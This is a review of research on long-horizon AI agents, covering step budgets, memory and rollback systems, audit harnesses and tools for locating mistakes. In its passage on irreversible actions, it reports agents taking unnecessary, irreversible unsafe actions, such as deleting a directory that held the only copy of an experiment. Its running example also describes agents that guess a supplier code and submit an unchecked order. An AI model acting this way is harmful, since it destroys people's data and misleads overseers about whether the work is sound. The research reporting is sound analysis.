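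The savings depend on the comparison. The last column of the table below shows cost per question divided by accuracy for Gemini 2.5 Pro on BrowseComp.

| Agent | Budget per tool | Accuracy | Cost per question | Cost per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10 | 10.3% | 5.2¢ | 50¢ |
| Standard | 100 | 12.6% | 9.9¢ | 79¢ |
| With tracker | 10 | 12.8% | 6.8¢ | 53¢ |

Liu and colleagues emphasise that the tracker with a budget of 10 matches the accuracy of the standard agent with a budget of 100 at 31% lower cost. But it costs 31% more than the standard agent with the same budget of 10, and about the same per correct answer. Most of the saving therefore comes from the lower budget, and the tracker recovers the accuracy that the agent would otherwise lose.

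It's also unclear how much of the benefit comes from the countdown. The agent with the tracker received search advice along with the budget numbers, and the researchers don't report results for an agent given only the advice.

### Planning and checking with a budget

A more elaborate system, BATS (Budget-Aware Test-time Scaling), adds planning and checking to the tracker. The agent first sorts the clues in a question into those that can produce candidate answers and those that only help check them. It then keeps a branching checklist, marking each item as pending, done, failed or partly done and recording how much budget it used. The agent never deletes finished items, so it can see what it has already tried.

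When the agent proposes an answer, a separate prompt checks the answer against each condition in the question. It then makes one of three decisions:

- It accepts the answer if every condition holds.
- It continues on the same path if a few conditions remain unverified, the approach looks sound and there is enough budget.
- It abandons the approach if the answer contradicts a condition, or if too little budget remains to fix it.

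After a failed check, the harness prompts the model to summarize what went wrong and what to try next, which can include returning to an earlier step. In the purchasing task, the harness could have the agent check where the supplier code came from before submitting the form.

With a budget of 100 searches and 100 page visits, BATS raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's BrowseComp accuracy from 12.6% to 24.6%. It also made 87 searches per question instead of 14, and cost about $1.10 instead of $0.10. Part of the gain came from using leftover budget for further attempts after an answer had passed the check. When BATS stopped at the first accepted answer, it scored 18.7%. Removing the checking step lowered that score to 15.4%, and removing planning as well lowered it to 14.6%, the same as with the tracker alone.

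A fairer comparison is to give the standard agent the same budget for repeated attempts and take a majority vote of its answers. BATS was still more accurate at every budget tested. On a Chinese-language counterpart of BrowseComp, BATS with early stopping reached 37% accuracy for about 23¢ per question, while repeated attempts cost more than 50¢ per question to reach the same accuracy.

### Tasks where the limit matters

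Liu and colleagues also tried the tracker on the 500 bugs in SWE-bench Verified, with a Gemini 3 Flash agent. Each cell below gives the share of bugs fixed and the average number of tool calls.

| Budget | Standard agent | With tracker |
|---|---|---|
| 50 calls | 36.8% (46.0) | 55.4% (45.7) |
| 60 calls | 53.2% (50.7) | not reported |
| 70 calls | 63.0% (53.6) | 70.0% (55.1) |

Here the limit caused failures, because 20 more calls let the standard agent fix another 26% of the bugs. With a limit of 50 calls, both agents made about 46, so the tracker's gain didn't come from making more calls. A likely explanation is that an agent told how many calls remain submits its fix in time.

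That explanation doesn't fit the results on a set of 114 customer-service tasks. The standard agent succeeded 59.0% of the time whether its budget was 30 or 50 calls, and it used the same average number of calls, so the limit had evidently stopped mattering. With the tracker, the success rate was nevertheless higher, at 61.4% with a budget of 30 and 63.2% with 50. The tracker's advice may have helped, or the difference may be chance.

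The limit also mattered on longer web tasks, at least for a strong model. *Odysseys* (Jang, Koh and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on work that spans several websites, such as compiling a spreadsheet of ten knee surgeons. With a limit of 100 steps, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 44.5% of the tasks and reached the limit in 39%. With 200 steps, it completed a much larger share, but the weaker Qwen 3.5 did not. In OSWorld 2.0, by contrast, GPT-5.5's scores stayed flat as its budget grew.

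Claude Opus 4.6 also used some of its steps poorly. In half of the 12 runs where it scored zero, it kept gathering information and never started the document it had to produce. It took only one action per step, while GPT-5.4 averaged about two.

### The supplier code with a limit of 150 steps

The purchasing example shows how a limit and a late return can cause a failure together. Suppose an agent that keeps the supplier code finishes the order in 120 steps, and the limit is 150. A second agent loses the code but notices early. It spends 8 steps going back to the email and 15 redoing work that depended on the code:

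120 + 8 + 15 = 143.

It finishes with seven steps to spare. A third agent notices only at the end, when more of the order depends on the wrong code, and the rework takes 40 steps:

120 + 8 + 40 = 168.

The harness stops this agent 18 steps short. A fourth agent guesses the code and never goes back. Changing the limit gives these results:

| Limit | Keeps the code | Returns early | Returns at the end | Never returns |
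|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | Cut off | Cut off | Cut off | Cut off |
| 130 | Correct order | Cut off | Cut off | Wrong order |
| 150 | Correct order | Correct order | Cut off | Wrong order |
| 170 | Correct order | Correct order | Correct order | Wrong order |

At a limit of 150 steps, an agent that has to go back has 22 steps left for rework, because the direct path takes 120 and the return takes 8. The third agent would have succeeded with either 18 more steps or an earlier return, so both the limit and the delay caused its failure. The fourth agent fails at every limit.

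A countdown would show the third agent that it has 30 steps left when it needs 48. If the agent can work out that it doesn't have enough steps, it should stop and tell the manager that the code is wrong. But the countdown could also lead it to submit the order as it stands. The countdown wouldn't help the fourth agent, which doesn't know that anything is missing.

### Estimating how much is needed

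Agents seem poor at this kind of estimate. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BAGEN*, recorded runs by five models on four kinds of task, including bug fixing and managing a warehouse. They then replayed each run. At every turn, they told the model how much it had used so far and asked it to give a range for how much more it would need or to declare the task impossible.

In all 20 combinations of model and task, the models underestimated how much more budget they would need more often than they overestimated it. On runs that failed, they still mostly predicted success after using 60% of the budget, and switched to predicting failure only in the last fifth. Models that completed more tasks weren't much better at estimating.

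Unlike Liu and colleagues' experiment, the study didn't test whether seeing the budget improves an agent's work, but it does suggest that a countdown alone isn't enough. *R³-Bench* (2026) likewise reports that models struggle to divide one budget among several problems, even though its tool-using agents could see how many actions they had used and how many were left.

### Finding out what the limit caused

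The most direct test is to rerun the same tasks at several limits. *CLASHarness* (Lai, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) did this with 600 tasks in which an agent has to resolve conflicting reports from other agents. The reference solutions take about ten steps on average and 18 at most.

| Agent | Passed with 20 steps | Passed with 40 steps | Reached the limit of 20 | Reached the limit of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
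| Claude Opus 5 | 25.2% | 27.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 20.3% | 27.2% | 40.7% | 2.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.8% | 29.2% | 66.8% | 19.2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 3.0% | 13.0% | 89.2% | 44.0% |

The 20-step limit hardly affected Claude Opus 5, but it hid most of what Gemini 3.8 Flash could do. Gemini 3.8 Flash did worse than Gemini 3.7 Flash at 20 steps, but better when it had enough steps. With a limit of 60, it passed 30.7%, and only 3.3% of its runs reached the limit, so raising it further would probably add little.

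Counting the runs that reach the limit is easier but overstates the harm. For the three Flash agents, doubling the limit cut the share of runs that reached it by 38 to 48 percentage points, but raised the pass rate by only 7 to 16 points. Some runs also succeed despite reaching the limit. In *Qiushi Engine on AstaBench E2E-Bench-Hard* (2026), three of a research agent's 40 runs reached their step limit, and one of them got a perfect score. That run had finished the research and was still checking it when it reached the limit.

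Counting cut-off runs can also understate the harm a limit does when the agent sees its budget, because the agent may rush to finish before the limit and fail as a result. Comparing scores at several limits would reveal this effect.

Another check is whether the agent was still making progress when the harness stopped it. The third agent in the purchasing example would still be correcting fields on the form at step 150, so it would probably benefit from more steps, unlike an agent that keeps pressing the submit button.

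Researchers can measure progress without rerunning the agent by scoring one long run at several points. *SceneActBench* (2026), a test of agents working with 3D scenes, scored saved stages of the same runs at limits from 10 to 150 steps. Scores on camera tasks rose by an average of 51.3 points between the lowest and highest limits, while scores on tasks with jointed objects barely changed. In *DeskCraft* (2026), Kimi K2.6 had 300 steps for each desktop task. It completed 17.0% of the tasks within 25 steps, 34.3% within 100 and 35.7% within 181. It completed no tasks after step 200. This method assumes that the agent would have worked the same way under a lower limit, which is doubtful if the agent knows the limit.

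Resuming the cut-off runs avoids that assumption. The harness restores the exact state in which it stopped the agent and allows more steps. If the agent then finishes, the step limit had prevented it from finishing earlier, although a mistake may have used up the steps. The 100 extra steps in CUA-Recovery don't show whether the limit was the obstacle, because the agents resumed shortly after a mistake, not where they had run out of steps. Resuming from the same state several times would also show how much the outcome depends on luck.

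Telling an agent how much budget is left makes sense only if the limit is high enough for the task, so researchers should check that first. *Seeing Is Not Acting* (2026), a test of agents handling clinical cases, did so with a reference program that needed at most 38 calls per case. Under the original limit, usually 40 actions, four models completed one of their 40 runs. The count was the same with a limit of 60, so those agents needed something other than more steps.

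### Choosing a limit

A low step limit penalises agents that go back to earlier steps. In the purchasing example, the agent that returns early uses 23 more steps than the one that guesses, and under a limit of 130 steps it gains nothing from them. If developers train or select agents under such a limit, and the score gives credit for a plausible but unchecked order, they may end up favouring the agent that guesses.

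A higher step limit also lets looping agents run longer. Suppose that in 100 runs with a limit of 150 steps, ten agents return to an earlier step at the end and ten are looping. Raising the limit to 168 uses 18 more steps in each of these 20 runs, or 360 in total, and produces ten more correct orders, at 36 extra steps each. With 40 looping agents, each additional correct order would take 90 extra steps. Raising the limit further, to 200, would only lengthen the loops.

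In real results, gains level off in a similar way. In *EpiBench* (2026), which tests agents on research questions, success improved when the limit rose from five tool calls to ten, but hardly changed at 15. *Learning from Trials and Errors* (2026) reports that an agent placing objects in a simulated home succeeded 51.5% of the time with 30 steps, 60.0% with 50 and 59.4% with 100. The drop at 100 steps is too small to show that the extra steps did harm.

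Lai and colleagues also measured the cost per solved task. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, it was $4.44 with a limit of 20 steps, $3.50 with 40 and $3.71 with 60. They present Gemini 3.5 Flash as wasting extra steps on rereading files and repeating commands, and it cost $8.69 per solved task with 40 steps. With 20 steps, it solved only 18 of the 600 tasks, at $39.54 each, so the higher limit was still better value despite the wasted steps.

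Developers can also keep a high limit and stop runs early when they seem likely to fail. When Lin and colleagues stopped runs as soon as the model output a statement that the task was impossible, they saved 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed runs. This also stopped some runs that would have succeeded, lowering the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

### Budgets in products and at work

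Some current products show the agent its budget. Anthropic's *Task budgets*, a manual page for a beta feature, describes a countdown that Claude can see as it works. The feature covers most recent models, including Claude Fable 5.2, and counts tokens instead of steps. It doesn't count old messages again when the harness resends them, so a long history doesn't reduce the budget at every step. Rereading an email would use only the tokens for the new call, the new copy of the text and any further reasoning.

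The countdown is advisory, and Claude may exceed the budget to avoid stopping mid-action. It is meant to help the model pace itself and finish with a summary instead of breaking off. Anthropic advises developers to measure what their tasks normally use before setting a budget, and to start near the 99th percentile of that usage. A budget that size leaves room for most of the returns to earlier steps and repairs that agents already make. The manual gives no figures on whether the countdown improves results.

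Anthropic also offers an enforced spending cap, which pauses a run and keeps its files and conversation. *Budgets* (Avilla, 2026) demonstrates the cap with an agent writing a market report. The agent made 11 tool calls and had written nothing when it reached its 10¢ cap and paused. After Avilla raised the cap to $5.00, the agent resumed and finished the report at a total cost of $1.83. On a benchmark with a 10¢ limit, the run would have counted as a failure. A company could use the pause to have someone review the last few actions before paying for more.

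With many deployed agents, a person intervenes long before the agent reaches a limit like those in benchmarks. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) surveyed practitioners about 86 systems in production or pilot use and interviewed 20 teams. They found that 68% of the deployed agents run for at most ten steps before a person intervenes. The teams accept less capable agents in return for more control and reliability.

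If a step means the same thing in both settings, the 120-step purchase order would involve at least 11 handovers to a person. At each one, the person could notice that the supplier code was missing, if they knew the form would need it. Short stretches also limit how many steps a loop can waste. But someone would still have to remember the code from one stretch to the next, or the agent would have to keep it in its notes.

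The 68% comes from a 2025 survey that relied partly on the researchers' own professional networks. The researchers caution against treating such figures as fixed estimates. Agents have become much more capable since then, so companies may now let them run longer before anyone checks on them.

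## Agents given a state record and a way to roll back

Some systems keep a structured record of what the agent has learned, so an agent with the supplier code in its notes doesn't have to return to the email. Others help the agent abandon a wrong path and return to an earlier step, and an agent that can do this easily needs fewer notes. These systems address different failures. Some use several times the usual number of tokens, while others use fewer than usual overall.

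### Notes linked to their sources

*FlowState* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces an agent's growing history with a set of notes. Each note has a name, a one-line summary, its full content, and links to related notes or to the tool result it came from. A note can record what the user wants, what the agent observed, a property such as a hotel's price, a judgement the agent made, or an output the agent can reuse.

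When a new request arrives, the harness shows the model an index of only the names and summaries of notes from earlier requests. At each step, the model can edit its notes on the current request, ask to open older ones, and take an action. An opened note appears at the next step, so the model can postpone an action that depends on it. The model can't change notes from earlier requests, but it can add a new note that replaces one.

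In the researchers' example, a user books hotel A for $200 and plans to reconsider if hotel B becomes cheaper. B later drops to $160. The agent opens the note on its booking decision, follows a link to the cancellation terms and finds an $80 fee. Switching would bring the total to $240, so the agent keeps hotel A.

The links could help with the supplier code too. If the agent notes only which vendor the maintenance team picked but links that note to the email, FlowState keeps the email's full text, and the agent can open it at step 140 and find the code under the signature. At step 12, the agent only needs to guess that the email might matter, which is easier than guessing that the code will.

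Li and colleagues tested FlowState on MemoryArena using DeepSeek-V4-Flash with thinking mode turned off. They left out web search because they found problems in its answer key.

| Area | Tasks completed, full history | Tasks completed, FlowState | Subtasks correct, full history | Subtasks correct, FlowState | Change in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 0 of 150 | 8 of 150 | 21.1% | 42.9% | −15% |
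| Group travel | 1 of 270 | 2 of 270 | 3.1% | 12.6% | −44% |
| Mathematics | 12 of 40 | 15 of 40 | 50.4% | 55.5% | −73% |
| Physics | 11 of 20 | 12 of 20 | 72.5% | 74.0% | −52% |

The clearest gains are in shopping and travel subtasks. The differences in completed travel, mathematics and physics tasks are one to three tasks each, so they could be due to chance. FlowState also raised the pass rate on customer-service tasks, from 58.0% to 78.0% for airline and from 73.7% to 81.6% for retail. It used about 40% fewer tokens on each benchmark.

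In one test, the harness showed the agent every old note in full instead of letting it open notes on demand. The agent got slightly more shopping subtasks right (44.7%) but completed five tasks instead of eight and used 2.6 times as many tokens. Opening notes on demand therefore mainly saves tokens. In another test, the harness automatically saved each request's final answer and tool results, and the agent wrote no notes. It could still open the old evidence, but it completed no shopping or travel tasks. Stored evidence was evidently not enough without notes written during the work.

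Even with FlowState, the agent planning group travel met 92% of the individual constraints but got only one in eight travellers' plans completely right. It met 88% with the full history, so forgotten facts probably explain few of these failures.

### When an old fact changes

Accurate notes can go out of date. In OSWorld 2.0's purchase-order task, for example, the message that raises the hardware limit doesn't mention any computer the agent refused under the old limit. An agent that updates only the limit will leave the refusal in place.

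*A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes StateGraph, which records the facts that each conclusion rests on. It looks for possible links between facts and conclusions using cues such as a shared task, a time window or the word "because". It then uses a language model to check whether each conclusion would still hold if the linked fact were false and everything else stayed the same. A link is strict if the conclusion would not hold, and weak if the fact supports the conclusion but isn't essential to it. StateGraph ignores pairs that merely share a subject.

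When a fact changes, StateGraph follows the links to the conclusions that depend on it. It marks a strictly dependent conclusion as out of date unless something else supports it, and a weakly dependent one as uncertain. It sends any planned action that relied on an outdated conclusion back for replanning. In the purchase-order task, the refusal would lose its support when the limit rose, so the agent would know to reconsider it. If the computer also came from an unapproved vendor, the refusal would stand.

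The researchers wrote the test set themselves, and it has only 50 cases. They scored how accurately each system identified the conclusions that a change had undermined, using F1, which penalises both missed conclusions and false alarms.

| System | One link away (15 cases) | Two links (15 cases) | Three or more (10 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| StateGraph | 82.7 | 79.3 | 75.1 |
| CUPMem, an earlier memory system | 75.8 | 62.9 | 49.1 |
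| Full history | 72.5 | 57.8 | 42.6 |

StateGraph used 12,500 tokens and 92 seconds per case. CUPMem, which the researchers reimplemented, used about 90,600 tokens. A simple search for similar notes used 3,500 tokens but did far worse.

The lead grows at longer distances, as expected if tracking links helps, but ten cases are too few to establish that. Wang and colleagues also no longer know how many runs they averaged, and they left out the results on whether agents went on to take the right action. Those results matter because a system could mark the refusal as out of date and the agent could still submit the form without the computer.

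StateGraph also found only 62.5% of the true dependencies in its search for candidate links. When it misses a link, an outdated conclusion still looks sound. The same model proposes and checks the links, so it may repeat its own mistakes. On MemoryAgentBench, a broader memory test, StateGraph scored 36.6%, while another system, A-MEM, scored 43.1%.

### Returning to an earlier page

Web agents usually have a back button but lack a good way to decide when to use it. *WebRollback* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) adds two prompts for this. With the first, a critic compares the page before and after every action and decides whether to continue. If not, the second prompt has a model review all the earlier steps and pick one to return to, which may be several pages back. The browser then loads that page's saved address. The harness removes the abandoned steps from the history and keeps a short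 lesson so the agent doesn't try the same path again.

The researchers ran 384 tasks on live websites three times each, with a limit of 16 steps. These are the results for the 342 tasks from WebVoyager:

| Model | Ordinary agent | With rollback |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38.1% | 44.3% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 49.6% | 51.9% |

The gain for Qwen is smaller than the variation between its runs. GPT-4o improved from 38.5% to 43.5% on a sample of 100 tasks. All of these models are old, and a stronger model may recover better without help.

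Rollback added almost no steps, but each step includes an extra model call for the critic. The critic also records useful details from each page, which could explain part of the gain if the ordinary agent had no such notes.

The share of runs that got stuck and had to restart or repeatedly press the back button fell from 19% to 7%. Agents with and without rollback performed about equally well with a limit of eight steps, and rollback helped only at higher limits.

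*Navigating the Infinite Dynamic Web Space* (Mo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a different approach, HintNavigator, which separates what the agent has seen from what it has done. One helper model keeps an updated list of facts from the pages. Another reads the past actions and the reasons for them, then writes a hint about what to do next. The main model sees the facts and the hint, then decides for itself what to do.

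In one example, the agent has to count a shop's reviews and opens the "Reports" menu, which has none. The hint is to go back and try "Marketing", where the agent finds them.

HintNavigator completed 36.5% of the 812 tasks in WebArena, a set of imitation websites, using Qwen2.5 72B. The best earlier agent completed 28.6% with the same model. The researchers also varied what the main model could see:

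| What the model saw | Runs with backtracking | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Facts only | 12.8% | 27.6% |
| Past actions only | 23.5% | 26.4% |
| Facts and past actions | 39.0% | 28.5% |
| Hint only | 37.0% | 30.1% |
| Facts and hint | 40.8% | 36.5% |

Adding past actions to the facts tripled the share of runs with backtracking but raised completion by less than one point. Replacing the past actions with a hint left backtracking almost unchanged and raised completion by eight points. So more backtracking by itself helped little. Agents seem to have needed both the facts they had already collected and advice on where to go next.

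Mo and colleagues compare these rates with a human range of 30% to 50%. That range comes from studies of ordinary browsing published in 2001 and 2007, so it doesn't show how often people would backtrack on these tasks.

HintNavigator makes three model calls per step, yet it completed only 8.3% of tasks that span several websites, compared with 12.5% when the model saw only the hint. The researchers suspect that facts from one site interfere with work on another. This is a serious weakness for work like the purchase order, which requires carrying facts from one site to another.

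### What a return can't undo

Loading an earlier page changes what the agent sees but not the website's records. If the agent has only searched and read, nothing else needs undoing. But if it has submitted a purchasing form, returning to the form may show it blank even though the order is still in the vendor's system. Undoing the order takes a new action, such as requesting a cancellation, which the vendor may refuse.

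A sent email is even harder to undo, because the copy is in someone else's mailbox. The agent can send a correction, but the recipient may already have acted on the first message. A spreadsheet edit is in between, because the agent can restore the old value if it knows it. That is a good reason to record the value before changing it.

Rolling back after such an action could even cause harm. WebRollback removes the abandoned steps from the history, so if the lesson it keeps omits that an order went through, the agent might place it again. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that payments and sent emails need special handling, and suggest that agents take more care before an action they can't reverse.

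Benchmarks make this problem easy to overlook, because researchers can restore a simulated desktop together with its inbox and bank account. A company can restore its own computers from a backup but not its vendor's records.

Agents don't seem to take this extra care reliably. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, audited 2,518 runs and found 65 unsafe actions. None was necessary for the task, 75% were irreversible, and agents took 97% of them without acknowledging any risk. One agent ran out of disk space while building a project and deleted the largest directory it could find. The directory held the only copy of a long-running experiment, yet the run passed. The two models that judged the actions often disagreed in this part of the audit, so the count is approximate.

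### A manager, an executor and an auditor

*LongHorizon-Harness*, released in August 2026, combines a state record with regular checks. It divides the work among three roles, usually filled by the same model:

1. A manager keeps a list of requirements, outputs and known facts, and chooses the next piece of work. It can't see or operate the computer.
2. An executor starts with a fresh context, does that piece of work and reports back.
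3. An auditor inspects the result without changing anything. The manager marks a requirement as complete only if the auditor's evidence supports it.

The harness then discards the executor's detailed history and starts another round, up to 25 in total. If an executor reported that the supplier code was missing, the manager could list it as an open item and send the next executor to the inbox. If the executor invented a code, the auditor would have to trace it to its source, because the form would look fine.

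On OSWorld 2.0, Qwen 3.7-Plus completed nine of the 108 tasks with this harness, compared with three in the original results. Its partial score rose from 21.5% to 35.2%, and it produced 3.6 times as many output tokens. On a subset of 34 tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 completed 12, up from seven. It completed eight tasks that it had previously failed, but failed three that it had previously completed.

The new harness also let the agent use command-line tools, while the original agents worked only through the screen, so these gains don't measure the effect of better memory alone. An agent that can search files and run scripts may complete more tasks even if it remembers no more than before.

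Two other benchmarks allow a fairer comparison, because Qwen 3.7-Plus worked through the same coding agent, Claude Code, with and without the new harness:

| Benchmark | Claude Code alone | With LongHorizon-Harness | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| WeaveBench (desktop programs and command line) | 51.8% | 80.7% | 2.3 times as many |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command line only) | 69.7% | 77.2% | 24% fewer |

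The extra tokens could explain part of the WeaveBench gain, since they allowed more attempts at repair. They can't explain the gain on Terminal-Bench. Neither comparison shows how much of the gain comes from the record, the fresh contexts or the audits.

One WeaveBench case shows how the record can break a loop. During a network traffic analysis task, a dialog box stopped responding. Without the new harness, Claude Code recognised the problem but kept returning to the dialog for more than 400 steps. With the harness, the manager recorded the failed attempt and listed the evidence still missing, and later executors collected that evidence. The score rose from 0.59 to 0.92.

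The harness still scored zero on 15 of the 43 OSWorld 2.0 tasks with unstated information. Its auditor can approve an outdated result if a user's new information hasn't replaced the old evidence, which is the problem StateGraph is designed to solve. In other runs, the agent interpreted the evidence correctly but put the answer in the wrong place or never submitted it.

### Finding the decisive step

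An agent that rolls back should ideally return to the step just before its first mistake. Rahman and colleagues had people mark that mistake in agent runs from terminal work, software engineering and biological data analysis. After a first mistake, agents solved the task in only 30.5% of runs, and in 38.5% they never noticed the mistake.

Feedback from the software seems to matter a great deal for recovering from mistakes. Software-engineering agents overlooked 76% of their first mistakes in their own reasoning but still solved 72% of those tasks, probably because failing tests exposed the errors. In terminal work, agents usually noticed the mistake but solved only 19% of the tasks. About 43% of all failed runs had no single decisive mistake, so the agents would have had no obvious step to return to.

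Leading models of early 2026 were poor at finding the step. The best judge identified it exactly in 26.8% of the failed software-engineering runs and 32.3% of the failed terminal runs. The researchers then trained Scout, a model with four billion parameters, on the human labels. They report that Scout located mistakes better than the much larger judges, including in biology runs, which it hadn't been trained on.

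To improve results, they had Scout choose among several finished runs of the same task:

| Benchmark | Runs per task | Single run | Gemini 3.1 Pro chooses | Scout chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 5 | 81.8% | 84.3% | 90.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | About 3 | 75.6% | 75.8% | 78.0% |

This doesn't show that finding the decisive step lets an agent repair its work. Scout chose the run it rated most likely to be correct overall, and nobody resumed a run from the mistake. Rahman and colleagues propose using such a model to warn an agent during a run, which would be a more direct remedy.

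Choosing among finished runs also multiplies the cost, and it suits only work that agents can safely repeat. A developer can have an agent attempt a coding task five times and discard four of the sets of changes, but five attempts at the purchase order could place five orders.

### Showing the workflow to a person

A person can also look for the mistake, but a long log is hard to read. *From Review to Reuse* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents Trace2Flow, which turns the log of a finished run into a graph. Boxes are steps, and arrows show which results each step used. Twenty regular users of AI agents reviewed finished runs, sometimes with the graph and sometimes with only the chat and the final output.

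In one run, the agent had to add new customer reviews to a spreadsheet. It read the existing reviews but never used them to filter out duplicates, so it added everything. The graph showed this as a missing arrow from the existing reviews to the filtering step. Most people who had the graph still overlooked the missing arrow. Two of the six judged the run correctly, compared with none of the five people without the graph.

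People spotted a missing branch more easily. When the agent failed to write some books to a third sheet, all five people with the graph judged the run correctly, as did four of the six without it. Across all tasks, people were right in 15 of 23 sessions with the graph and 7 of 23 without it.

Every run in the study contained an error, so someone who distrusted every run would have had a perfect score, and the study can't show whether the graph also causes false alarms. The graph did improve people's understanding, since they recalled 94% of the agent's main steps with it and 78% without it.

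The graph worked best when people compared it with other sources, such as the prompt and the output. Those who did were right in 11 of 13 sessions, while the two who looked only at the graph were both wrong. Wu and colleagues showed the graph after the run had finished, when a user can still delete duplicate reviews but can no longer stop a purchase order.

### Matching the remedy to the failure

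The same wrong supplier code can call for quite different remedies, depending on how it got into the form:

| What went wrong | Remedy that fits | What it still depends on |
|---|---|---|
| The agent never scrolled down to the code | An auditor that checks the form against its sources | The auditor opening the right email |
| The harness dropped the email | FlowState's linked notes | The agent having linked a note to the email |
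| The code was in view, but the agent ignored it | A short list of relevant facts, as in HintNavigator | The list including the code |
| The team changed vendors, so the code is out of date | StateGraph's links between facts and conclusions | A recorded link from the vendor to the code |
| The agent is searching in the wrong place | WebRollback or HintNavigator | Enough steps left, and nothing irreversible done |
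| The agent keeps repeating a failed action | A record of failed attempts, as in LongHorizon-Harness | Another way to get the information |
| The agent guessed the code and moved on | An independent audit, or a person with a workflow graph | The check happening before submission |

Training agents on examples of recovery could help with several of these failures. A budget display helps only if the agent recognizes that work remains. A visible gap in the history may prompt the agent to return to an earlier step, whereas a summary that hides the gap would not.

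The guessed supplier code is the hardest case for systems that rely on the agent's own judgement, because an agent that thinks the form is complete has no reason to open an old note or turn back. WebRollback's critic may see only a page that accepted the code. A simple rule in the harness could help. Before any irreversible action, the agent would have to name the source of each value it enters, and the harness would open that source (one email, for the supplier code) to check the value.
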